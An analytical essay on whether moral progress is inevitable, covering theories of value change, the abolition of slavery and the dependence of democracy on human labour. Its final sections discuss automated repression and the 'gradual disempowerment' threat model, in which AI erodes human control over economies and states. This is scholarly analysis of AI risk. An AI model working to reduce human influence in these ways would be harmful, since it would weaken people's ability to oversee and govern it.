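### Wealth, security and exchange

The psychologist Steven Pinker credits the decline of violence partly to states that keep the peace and to trade, which makes other people worth more alive than dead. He also credits reading and travel, which let people see life from a stranger's point of view. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think moral attitudes respond to such conditions because evolution gave humans a flexible moral psychology. People tend to restrict their concern to their own group when outsiders bring disease, raids or competition for food, and can extend it to others when these threats recede. On this view progress is real but fragile, since hard times can reverse it, and so can a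 politician who convinces voters that foreigners are dangerous.

Huemer considers a similar idea and raises two difficulties. The first is that humans lived in poor societies for nearly all their history, so evolution had no chance to prepare them for rich ones. The second is that the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure, yet they oppressed everyone else. Buchanan and Powell's version largely escapes the first difficulty, because foragers also met both dangerous and useful strangers, and a flexible response would have helped them long before anyone was rich. The second is harder to answer. Aristocrats lived with more violence than most people in rich countries do now, but they also lived off other people's work, which gave them a strong reason not to see those people as equals. Security may make people more generous only when they have little to lose by it.

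Survey evidence favours the social explanation. The World Values Survey has asked people in almost 100 countries about their values over four decades. According to the Blog of the APA, support for freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance has risen in nearly every country surveyed. A society's wealth, education and access to information predict that support better than its main religion or its part of the world. (This is a correlation, and tolerant societies may also find it easier to become rich.)

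The philosopher Nathan Cofnas uses explanations of this kind to debunk Huemer's. Debunking a belief means showing that people would hold it whether or not it was true. Cofnas argues that many people favour equal rights out of self-interest, because most of them would do badly in a hierarchy. He also argues that prosperous, orderly societies make it easier to feel empathy, and that empathy itself evolved because it helped our ancestors reproduce. If so, liberal values could spread around the world even if there were no moral truths.

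The philosopher Nicholas Smyth has a good reply. He points out that security, education and contact with other people are also the conditions in which mathematics and science do well. Nobody would expect fear and ignorance to produce better physics, so on his view we shouldn't expect them to produce better ethics either. The reply depends on people learning moral truths in roughly the way they learn other truths, which is much of what Cofnas disputes. Neither side's argument is decisive, but Huemer's claim that only moral truth can explain the trend is too strong. Even if Smyth is right, moral progress depends on these conditions, so a society that lost its security or its schools could also lose its moral knowledge.

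### Judging the past by the standards of the present

People today got their values from the same history that they are judging, so it is no surprise that history seems to have moved towards them. A simple model shows how strong this illusion can be. Suppose a society's values wander at random, taking n steps of equal length. Measure how far the values are after t steps from where they finally end up. With each step counted as one unit, the average squared distance is

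n − t.

In a random walk, the distance between earlier positions and the final one shrinks steadily to zero. If moral views changed this way, people at the end of the walk would look back and see a long approach to their own opinions, although nothing had guided it.

Societies have influenced one another's values, so their agreement is weaker evidence for Huemer's view than it would be if each had changed independently. He can still answer that separate random walks would not have brought so many societies to much the same place, but this assumes that independence. MacAskill and Moorhouse list cases in which the strong changed the values of the weak. Britain pressed other countries to give up the slave trade. The American government pressed the Mormon Church to abandon polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.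 So pressure can produce sincere agreement within a few generations, and it could have spread worse values in the same way.

A better answer is to use standards that almost everyone shares. Researchers have found that people in very different cultures value security, fairness and care for their families. By those standards, the decline of murder, famine and child mortality is progress. Other changes, such as growing acceptance of homosexuality, don't pass this test so easily. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 94% of people in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% in Nigeria. Someone who calls growing acceptance progress needs an argument that one side is mistaken, and the number of people on each side doesn't provide one. One such argument is that many objections to homosexuality rest on the false claim that it doesn't occur in nature.

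Values around the world may not even be converging. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared answers to the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries had moved further apart, most sharply on tolerance. These gaps can grow even while almost every country becomes more liberal, if the most liberal countries change fastest. The finding counts against Huemer's comparison with astronomy, though he allows that convergence may take centuries.

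### Reversals and growing harms

After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote. By the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken it away from most of them, and they didn't get it back securely until 1965. Huemer wrote that democracy appeared ready to take over the globe, but the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. A believer in the moral arc can say that the arc is long and such setbacks are temporary. In the American case this turned out to be right, after most of a century. But without a deadline, the claim is as hard to test as the loosest kind of determinism.

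The harm people do to farmed animals is a more serious problem for the claim, because it has grown as societies became richer and more liberal. Factory farms did not exist in 1900. By 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. People kill about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens can suffer, as seems likely, this harm may outweigh a great deal of progress elsewhere.

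Defenders of the moral arc can point to growing concern for animals, which may eventually change the law. But Cohen's mechanism gives little reason to expect this, because animals can't organise and a hen's resistance barely affects a farmer. Reform would have to come from people who gain little from it. The same could be true of digital minds if developers design them never to complain, or even to enjoy their servitude.

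Whether a change counts as progress or loss also depends on one's moral theory. Some utilitarians think it is good to create more happy people. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, so on this view the switch to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Most people would reject that conclusion.

### Whether reflection would bring people together

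MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people with power would work out what is truly good and act on it, even if people one day have great wealth, plenty of time to think and AI advisers wiser than any philosopher. A believer in moral progress might put more hope in the future than in the past because of these conditions.

MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) defines a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half the value of the best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve if things went exceptionally well. *Better Futures* holds that few possible futures are this good, so people would have to agree on a very narrow target.

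Present agreement is weak evidence that people's moral views would converge on reflection. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. But those purposes could diverge once technology lets people pursue them much further. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters might choose a life of unbroken bliss. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences matters might consider that life nearly worthless, because a person in it would hardly want anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

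Their main argument applies whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, people may not like them, and the correct view might seem alien to almost everyone. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may accept the truth and ignore it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If there are no objective moral truths, people start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways, and nothing would lead them to the same answer. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

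AI advisers could correct factual errors and bad logic, which cause much of today's moral disagreement. But people may choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do. Wealth might help too, because people who have everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. As a rough test, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn around $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is weak evidence. Still, some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as a desire to own as many galaxies as possible.

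King's hope requires much less than this. A world without slavery, torture or hunger could achieve far less than half of what is possible and still be much more just than ours. So a person can accept the whole argument and still believe that history bends towards justice. But the argument undermines the belief that people can leave the largest questions about the future to wiser descendants, who are bound to agree on the answers.

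### What bargaining could still achieve

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get almost everything it wanted. Similarly, a minority who cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, if doing so were cheap.

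Such bargains work best between people who want different kinds of things. Two groups that want to devote every galaxy to the worship of different gods have little to offer each other, and either would find it easier to bargain with environmentalists. The same problem arises if more resources are always better according to both the correct moral view and its rivals. Supporters of the correct view would then achieve roughly what they could with their own share of resources.

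Threats could ruin this kind of trade. If one person cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to torture animals unless the first pays. Even if people carry out only a few such threats, the damage could outweigh much of the good, particularly if suffering counts for more than happiness. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Partly because of arguments about trade, he now puts it at 5–10%. These numbers are his judgements, and they depend heavily on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible.

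### If power changes hands

Cohen's argument implies that progress will weaken if rulers can ignore resistance or suppress it easily. Strikes and revolts work because rulers need workers and soldiers. If machines could do both jobs, an unjust institution would lose much of the instability that Cohen describes without becoming more just.

Huemer's theory is more optimistic, since moral truth doesn't depend on who is in charge. If he is right, even a small ruling group should tend towards liberal values in the long run. His own example of the aristocrats counts against this. They had leisure, education and power for centuries, but as a class they did not discover that other people were their equals. Cofnas's account, that liberal values appeal to most people's self-interest, explains this more easily. It also implies that shifting power to a few who gain from hierarchy should weaken those values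 in practice, even if the public still holds them.

Buchanan and Powell think tolerance depends largely on whether ordinary people remain secure. Comfortable citizens might stay tolerant even under rulers who ignored their opinions, but a sudden loss of income or safety could turn them against outsiders.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that concentrated power is dangerous even if the powerful mean well. If most people would come to the right values after reflection, a dictator might too, and the future could still go well. They think this is unlikely, so they hope for a bargain among those with power, at least some of whom have the right values. A small group is less likely to include anyone with those values. Sharing power widely isn't enough, because a majority could still ban what the minority with the right values cared about most.

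## The abolition of slavery as a test of moral inevitability

Historians have argued for about eighty years over why Britain turned against slavery, so abolition is a good test of whether a great moral change had to happen. Slavery was normal in ancient Greece and Rome, much of the Islamic world, and large parts of Africa and Asia. Enslaved people resisted, and philosophers and churchmen often had doubts. But Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University, told 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century nobody organised a movement to abolish slavery altogether. Earlier critics attacked particular practices, or objected to the enslavement of people who shared their religion.

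### From a rejected petition to a worldwide ban

*Ending the Slave Trade* (Morgan, 2010) calls abolition an improbable event. Between 1780 and 1810, ships carried about 80,000 captive Africans across the Atlantic each year, and most Europeans considered them ordinary cargo. In 1783, a British court heard an insurance claim over the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 people overboard. The Lord Chief Justice said the case was the same as if horses had been thrown overboard. That year the Quakers, a small Protestant denomination, sent Parliament their first petition against the trade, and the House of Commons dismissed it.

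Public opinion changed quickly after that, but changing the law took much longer. In 1788 a petition from Manchester had 11,000 signatures, equal to about a fifth of the town's population.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1787 | Twelve people, nine of them Quakers, found a society in London to end the slave trade |
| 1791–1804 | Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolt, win their freedom and found Haiti |
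| 1792 | The Commons votes to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords doesn't agree; Denmark announces a ban from 1803 |
| 1807 | The United States and Britain both pass laws against the trade |
| 1833–1838 | Britain ends slavery in its Caribbean colonies, after a period of forced "apprenticeship" |
| 1848 | France frees the people enslaved in its colonies |
| 1850 and 1867 | Brazil and then Cuba stop importing captives, under British pressure |
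| 1865 | The United States ends slavery after a civil war |
| 1888 | Brazil ends slavery |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia and Yemen ban slavery |
| 1980 | Mauritania bans slavery |

The 1807 law freed nobody who was already enslaved. Many campaigners expected slavery to fade once the supply of captives stopped, and they began to press for emancipation only when it didn't. When emancipation came, the British government paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output, and gave the freed people nothing.

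### Whether slavery was already dying

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain gave up slavery when it no longer needed it. In his account, profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's early industry, but by the late eighteenth century the Caribbean plantations were in decline, with exhausted soil, rising costs and strong foreign competition. Industrialists also resented the protected market that kept colonial sugar expensive.

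The historian Seymour Drescher attacked the claim of decline in *Econocide* (1977), and most specialists now think he was right. When Parliament banned the trade, British ships were carrying about half of all captives and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising. Decline came after the ban, and Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* reports that British Caribbean sugar production fell by nearly 25% over the next 35 years, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Some historians, including Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden, still defend a version of the decline thesis (Drescher 2011, *Antislavery Debates*). But Brown told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

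Britain also spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year. Naval patrols, diplomacy and legal costs account for only 0.05%, and most of the rest is a guess at the business Britain would have done if it had kept the slave trade. The patrols were still expensive enough that politicians tried to end them. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied the votes on whether to continue the patrols and found that principle explained support better than anything else.

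Self-interest also helps to explain why some slave owners accepted an end to the slave trade. Morgan points out that many planters in older colonies such as Barbados had little need for new captives. A ban would raise the price of the people they already owned and slow the growth of newer colonies that competed with them. Denmark's finance minister, who pushed through the Danish ban, was himself the largest slave owner in the Danish Caribbean. He and his colleagues expected Britain and France to ban the trade soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. But these motives gave nobody a reason to free the people already enslaved.

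A newer economic explanation, that the growth of industry led British towns to petition against slavery, doesn't require slavery to have been unprofitable. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 antislavery petitions that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. To test whether industry led to petitions, they measured it using two things the campaign couldn't have influenced, underground coal and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills. As industry grew, places with these advantages sent more petitions.

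Figueroa and Fouka then looked at how members of Parliament voted on the details of emancipation in 1833. Manufacturers were more likely than other members to side with the enslaved, for example by supporting lower payments to slave owners. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30% of the merchants there. Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because only 7% of titled aristocrats had such links and they were no keener on abolition than the merchants. Manufacturers also talked more about fairness and harm in their speeches, even when the subject wasn't slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it.

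This is the best evidence that abolition had deep economic causes. But it compares places within a country that already had an antislavery movement. It shows who joined and how they voted, but not whether industrialists would have started such a movement if no one else had.

### What the revolts changed

Saint-Domingue was the richest slave colony in the Americas when its enslaved workers revolted in 1791. They defeated their owners and then the army Napoleon sent to restore French control. Williams and the historian C.L.R. James thought this revolution, more than the American one, led to abolition. According to an essay on Bunk, many historians still ignore their argument.

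Slave revolts at first hindered and later helped the British campaign for abolition. When Parliament debated the slave trade again in 1796, the violence in Saint-Domingue and the Terror in France had made abolition look dangerous, and the campaign lost nearly a decade. Drescher notes that the leaders of later revolts in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 tried to limit violence and negotiate, which strengthened the abolitionists in Britain.

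Like Joshua Cohen's argument, an appeal to slave revolts doesn't easily explain why abolition came when it did, since enslaved people had rebelled for thousands of years. Unlike earlier rebels, those of 1831 already had the support of a large, organised public in Britain. The revolts and the British campaign probably each made the other more effective, so it makes little sense to ask which of them ended slavery.

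### How opposing slavery became useful

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) starts from the fact that many people thought slavery was wrong long before anyone tried to end it. Brown compares this with his own habit of eating meat, which he considers indefensible. People rarely act on such beliefs, so he thinks historians should explain why some people did in the case of slavery.

The Quakers of Pennsylvania were well placed to begin campaigning against slavery. They had no clergy who could silence dissenters, and they lived where slavery existed but the economy didn't depend on it. By the 1770s they were expelling members who owned slaves. Quakers in Barbados, where sugar dominated the economy, never became significant abolitionists. Even in London, wealthy Quakers at first refused to lobby Parliament because they didn't want to attract attention.

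The American Revolution made slavery a political issue. American colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked why enslaved Africans didn't have them too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while they owned slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anybody, but each had treated slavery as something for which people could be blamed, so opposing it became a way to show virtue. After Britain lost the war, many Britons wanted to prove that their empire was still moral. Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, set out to build a national campaign and worked on little else for twenty years. Supporters were easy to recruit because a person in Nottingham gave up almost nothing by signing a petition.

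Without the Revolution, Brown thinks, the British elite would have kept quiet about a system that enriched everyone except the enslaved. American and Caribbean planters would also have united against any interference from London. He thinks the movement was unlikely to start, but once it existed, success was "far more likely", because campaigners could wait for a lucky turn in politics. They got one in 1806, when a government that included several long-standing opponents of the trade took office for about a year. They got another in 1832, when an electoral reform unrelated to slavery weakened the planters' allies in Parliament.

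### Electricity and neckties

William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he asks whether abolition is more like electricity or neckties. Almost every society that learns about electricity uses it, and it is hard to imagine them doing otherwise. Men also wear neckties to formal occasions almost everywhere, but they could easily have worn something else. Since both are nearly universal, we can't tell which one abolition resembles from the fact that slavery is now illegal everywhere.

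MacAskill's case that slavery might have survived has four main premises:

1. Slavery was profitable when Britain ended it.
2. Machines would not have made it useless. Mechanical harvesting became common in the American South only after the Second World War, and enslaved people have also been servants, craftsmen, officials and victims of sexual exploitation.
3. Liberal ideas would not have ended it automatically, because societies can tolerate contradictions for a very long time. The state of Mississippi, for example, ran a prison farm much like a plantation for most of the twentieth century.
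4. The movement that did end slavery depended on unusual events.

The historian David Eltis doubts that the fourth premise matters so much. He thinks the spread of liberal ideas in northwestern Europe made abolition likely, whoever led it. French thinkers such as Condorcet did condemn slavery independently of the British. But the French campaign drew on the British one, since Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolition society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson.

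These premises make it quite plausible that slavery could have lasted much longer, but they give weaker support to the idea that it might still be common and legal today. MacAskill points out that Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, and that Soviet camps and colonies held about six million people at their peak. These examples show that industrial economies can use forced labour. But Germany's system lasted only until it lost the war, and the Soviet government released most of its prisoners after Stalin died. So the examples show that forced labour can return in a modern state, but not that it can last there for centuries.

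Wyman-McCarthy's critique of MacAskill, *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, agrees that almost all current scholars think mass opposition to slavery might never have arisen. But Brown's reason for thinking so stresses the unusual moment, while MacAskill's stresses the choices of activists. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to imitate the abolitionists, because if the moment was decisive, equally brave people would have failed a generation earlier. Wyman-McCarthy adds that researchers now tend to see several overlapping movements, with Black and white activists, rather than a single one. If so, abolition probably depended less on any one person.

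In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill tells a story of moral pioneers and leaves out violence. He notes that MacAskill's book never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Saint-Domingue, or, apparently, the American Civil War. MacAskill says that he covers only part of the history because he wants to explain why people who benefited from slavery attacked it. This is a fair answer for the British campaign, but not for the United States, where slavery ended only after a war. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* also accuses MacAskill of treating moral and economic causes as separate. Figueroa and Fouka's results support this criticism, since they suggest that industry helped abolition by changing whose moral opinions counted.

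Brown is more cautious than some of his readers. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but adds that he isn't calling today's consensus against it unlikely or highly contingent. He was bolder with 80,000 Hours, where he called the changes of the nineteenth century very unlikely. If Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. He says "there's no way to know" how events would then have gone.

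### Why nearly two hundred countries are not two hundred tests

The natural way to test whether a change was inevitable, like the use of electricity, or contingent, like the wearing of neckties, is to compare societies that developed separately, as determinists do with the Aztecs and the Spanish. Abolition offers almost no such cases, because it spread from country to country. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the remaining slave trade. Britain bribed some governments and threatened others. According to *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), treaties against the trade extended from Europe to the Americas, the Arab world and Africa by the mid-nineteenth century, and allowed for military enforcement.

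Brown even claims that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an obvious exception, and Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, before the British campaign began. But both belonged to the same Atlantic world as Britain, and people there were reading the same arguments about rights.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that we begin with no idea how likely abolition is, so that every probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible. If it then happens in s out of n independent trials, the chance that it would happen in another is

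(s + 1)/(n + 2).

If a hundred countries had each abolished slavery independently, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 101/102, or 99%, probability of abolition in the next independent case. If one country abolished it and the other ninety-nine followed, there has been only one trial, and the probability is 2/3. Either way, we would see a hundred countries that had abolished slavery. With a single trial, the estimate also depends mostly on our starting assumptions.

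We could also count earlier failures to ban slavery. An essay from the Acton Institute describes how the founders of several British colonies, from Providence Island in the Caribbean to Georgia, tried and failed to keep slavery out. 80,000 Hours treats it as a big clue that a lasting effort to ban slavery began only once in history. This is good evidence against the view that any civilisation will turn against slavery if it has enough time to think. It is much weaker evidence against the view that industry leads to abolition, because none of the earlier societies was industrial. The first country to industrialise did turn against slavery, and its success left later ones little chance to start their own movements. We therefore can't tell whether they would have done so independently, just as we can't tell whether an inventor who stopped work when a rival succeeded would have succeeded too.

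Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown, suggested looking for a common cause behind related reforms, as Huemer does. Consistent with this, Figueroa and Fouka found that industrial parishes sent more petitions for electoral reform and for the rights of religious minorities. But reforms can cause each other. Brown thinks the campaign for women's rights came directly out of the campaign against slavery, in which case the two are not separate pieces of evidence.

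### When, how and whether slavery would end

The evidence that abolition was contingent is strongest for its timing. In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade from 1796. British ships were then carrying roughly 40,000 people a year, so they took more than 400,000 across the Atlantic between 1796 and the actual ban. If the Lords had agreed, ships from other countries would have taken some of these people anyway, but probably not all. Emancipation could also have come much later. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, reportedly would have been satisfied to see slavery end within seventy years.

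The route was not fixed either, since slavery ended by revolt in Haiti, by purchase in the British colonies and by war in the United States. Which of these happened made a great difference to people's lives. Britain paid the owners, and the freed people had to keep working for them for several more years. Brown also notes that European governments later used the fight against slavery as an excuse to colonise Africa.

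It is much harder to say whether slavery would have ended at all. The evidence suggests that it was not about to collapse under its own costs, but doesn't show that it would have lasted forever. Figueroa and Fouka's findings give some reason to expect that an industrial country would eventually have turned against it. A ban in every country is a further step, and it took more than a century even with the world's strongest navy supporting it. An estimated 20% of Ethiopia's population was still enslaved in the 1930s. If Britain had never taken up abolition, the most likely result may be a world in which some countries ban slavery and others still allow it.

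## Whether democracy depends on the value of human labour

Industry helped to end slavery in Britain by giving power to people who had little to lose from abolition. Democracy may owe even more to industry, and in that case a technology that made human labour nearly worthless could undo it. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, made this argument in 2021. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred.
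2. Social trends that have lasted a couple of centuries often reverse. Some ancient Greek states were close to full democracies for about that long. Witch-hunting took off in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens of thousands of people or more, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.
3. Democracy spread partly because industry gave elites less reason to fear it and more reason to fear refusing it.
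4. Automation would take away both reasons.
5. So democracy will probably recede.

Garfinkel gave a roughly four-in-five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live under democracy than today. If he is right, voting rights are a moral achievement that depends on economic conditions, and people who believe history tends toward moral progress can't assume these rights will outlast those conditions.

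### How much the historical record can show

A simple rule gives nearly the same number. Suppose we come across a trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted t years so far, the chance that it lasts at least T more is

t/(t + T).

For democracy, which is about two hundred years old, the rule gives a 200/1,200 chance, or about 17%, of lasting another thousand years, and an 83% chance of ending before then. But because the rule uses only a trend's age, it gives much the same answer for industry, which is about as old, and Garfinkel thinks rich countries are very unlikely to give up industry in the coming centuries.

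The answer also depends on which trends we compare democracy with. Christianity, Islam and the state all spread and never went away. A reader pointed out to Garfinkel that "often" could mean 5% of a very large number of trends. Garfinkel liked the idea of a database of trends and suggested logging those that historians remark on in a few well-documented periods. Dictatorship is an awkward case for him because it was the norm for five thousand years and then lost ground within two hundred. The historical record is a good reason not to take democracy for granted, but the prediction depends mostly on the economic explanation.

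### What elites fear from democracy, and from refusing it

Garfinkel takes that explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2005). In their model, a small elite rules everybody else and opposes democracy because a majority could vote to tax the elite's income or divide up its land. But the citizens can strike, riot or revolt, most easily during a crisis such as a war or a failed harvest. The elite can then use force, offer concessions or share power. It usually gives up less by offering concessions than by sharing power, but the citizens have good reason not to trust concessions, because the elite can take them back once the crisis is over. Giving citizens the vote makes the promise of lasting concessions credible, because they will still have the vote when they can no longer threaten a revolt.

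The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu and Robinson a share of that year's economics prize, explains the idea with a small model. Everyone owns an equal asset, which earns A in the open economy or a smaller amount, B, in hidden work. The elite will take whatever it can, so the citizens hide their assets, and the elite still manages to take a share θ of what they earn. A revolt always succeeds, but the fighting destroys part of the economy and leaves only a fraction μ. The citizens gain by revolting if

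μA > (1 − θ)B.

Suppose B is 80% of A and the elite takes half of the hidden income. Citizens then gain from a revolt if more than 40% of the economy would survive it, and the elite is better off granting the vote because it would lose more in a revolution. If less would survive, the citizens' threat to revolt is not credible and the elite keeps power. If both sides could make binding promises, the elite would never democratise, because buying the citizens off would cost it less. Germany came close to this in the 1880s, when it created a basic welfare state without extending the vote. The Academy attributes this to well-organised workers, who can threaten revolt so often that they can trust the elite to keep paying.

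Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy and more to fear from unrest. A government can easily tax land or divide it among peasants, while a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Forced labour seems to work better on plantations than in industry, so industrialists lose less when voters ban it. They also gain from some of what voters want, such as public schools. But unrest does more damage to a factory than to land, because a factory relies on skilled workers and a chain of suppliers. Industry also brought workers together in cities, where they could threaten the government, and early industrial states armed many of them in mass armies.

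Acemoglu and Robinson find this pattern in Latin America. When Guatemala, Venezuela, Brazil and Chile gave the rural poor a say in government, the poor demanded land, and each country had a coup. In Costa Rica, where smallholders grew the coffee and there were few large estates, democracy has lasted since 1948.

### How well the theory fits the evidence

Rich countries are much more likely to be democracies. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, reports that in the postwar period 75% of countries in the top fifth by development were democracies, compared with 9% in the bottom two fifths. But this doesn't show that wealth causes democracy, and Acemoglu and Robinson called their own account of the link "only a conjecture". In a later study of 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, they and two colleagues found that income per person tended to fall before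 a country became democratic, and that democracy eventually raised it by 20 to 25%. So the link exists partly because democracy makes countries richer. The fall in income beforehand fits the idea that elites concede power in a crisis.

Manufacturing employment is a closer test of the theory, which is about what workers can threaten rather than how rich they are. Sam van Noort's *Industrialization and Democracy* (2021) uses data on manufacturing jobs in 145 countries from 1845 to 2015. It finds that all the highly developed countries of the West and East Asia democratised when about a quarter of their workers were in manufacturing. Van Noort argues that a large industrial workforce is more likely to mobilise and harder to suppress.

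If that is right, we might expect democracy to weaken when factories close. Boix notes that manufacturing fell from over a fifth of European jobs in 1970 to less than a tenth by the mid-2010s, yet most of western Europe stayed democratic. Garfinkel could answer that the workers moved to shops and offices, where they still paid taxes and could still strike. Full automation would leave them no other jobs to move to. Poorer countries might also never reach the quarter that van Noort describes, because, as Boix points out, companies with robots have little reason to build factories where labour is cheap.

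Researchers have also tested whether elites give way to threats. According to the Academy, Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that governments were more likely to extend the vote when such events had recently happened nearby. Haggard and Kaufman studied about 60 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over wealth in more than half. Treisman found popular mobilisation before at least 75% of 270 moves towards democracy since 1800, but thought that only a third were deliberate choices by the elite. He attributed the rest to rulers' mistakes, such as misjudging their opponents, though the Academy objects that his definition of a mistake is extremely wide. Even so, democracy seems to follow popular pressure much more reliably than it follows elites' calculations.

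The part about land is weaker. *Landowners and Democracy*, a 2017 article in World Politics, describes landowners who accepted democracy because a stubborn rural insurgency had made repression too expensive. Others supported it as a way to control the army. These cases suggest that landowners don't always resist democracy, but they support the idea that elites give way when refusing would do them too much harm.

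Democracy is already declining. V-Dem's latest count, reproduced in beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, was 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Democracy for the average person had fallen back to its 1978 level, and the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Democracy Without Borders adds that 74% of people live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies. The 74% would fall to about 56% if V-Dem did not judge India to be an autocracy.

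These figures support Garfinkel's warning that the trend can reverse, but they are poor evidence for his explanation. Most people still work for a living, so something other than the end of human labour must have caused the decline so far.

### What automation would change

The Academy's model assumes that every revolt succeeds. Let q be the chance that it does, and suppose that people who revolt and fail get nothing. Revolt then pays if

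qμA > (1 − θ)B.

In the earlier example, if 80% of the economy would survive, the citizens need more than a 50% chance of winning. Automated police and soldiers would reduce q, perhaps to almost zero.

But automation would also reduce the right-hand side. People who can't earn a living have little to lose, so they might revolt even with a small chance of success. They would have more reason to revolt but less ability to do it, and the result may depend on timing. The public could force a settlement if jobs disappear while the army is still made up of human soldiers, but probably not if the army is automated first. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel 2026), a literature review, treats the automation of labour and rising inequality as the main threats to democracy, and automated armies and cheaper repression as contributing causes. The model suggests that these contributing causes could decide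 the outcome.

Elites would also have more to fear from voters. Garfinkel expects that if most people lived on welfare and a few on investments, demands for redistribution would grow, and nobody could say that the rich had earned their money by working. Owners would also no longer need the workers that schools supply.

In 2005 Acemoglu and Robinson called democracy's future "bright", partly because human skill was becoming more valuable. A government can't confiscate a surgeon's skill, and if it taxes her too heavily, she can work less. But it could tax or seize a surgical robot, and the robot would keep working. If machines replace skilled people, one of the main reasons for their optimism disappears, and the owners of the machines may come to fear voters as landowners once did.

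### Gradual disempowerment

Garfinkel worries that a few people will rule the rest. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a further danger, in which the rulers lose control too. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
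3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, humans will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

No AI has to rebel for this to happen. Every system could do exactly what its user asked.

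Companies need people to make things and to buy them. Kulveit and colleagues say that American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Boix, however, cites a labour share that fell from about 64% in the postwar decades to 58% later. If AI does the work, wages disappear, and so does most people's spending unless someone redistributes the profits. Competition pushes firms in this direction, since a firm that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't. The change may begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

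Culture has so far depended on people to preserve and spread it. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems can invent ideas and pass them on, a harmful ideology could spread without healthy human followers.

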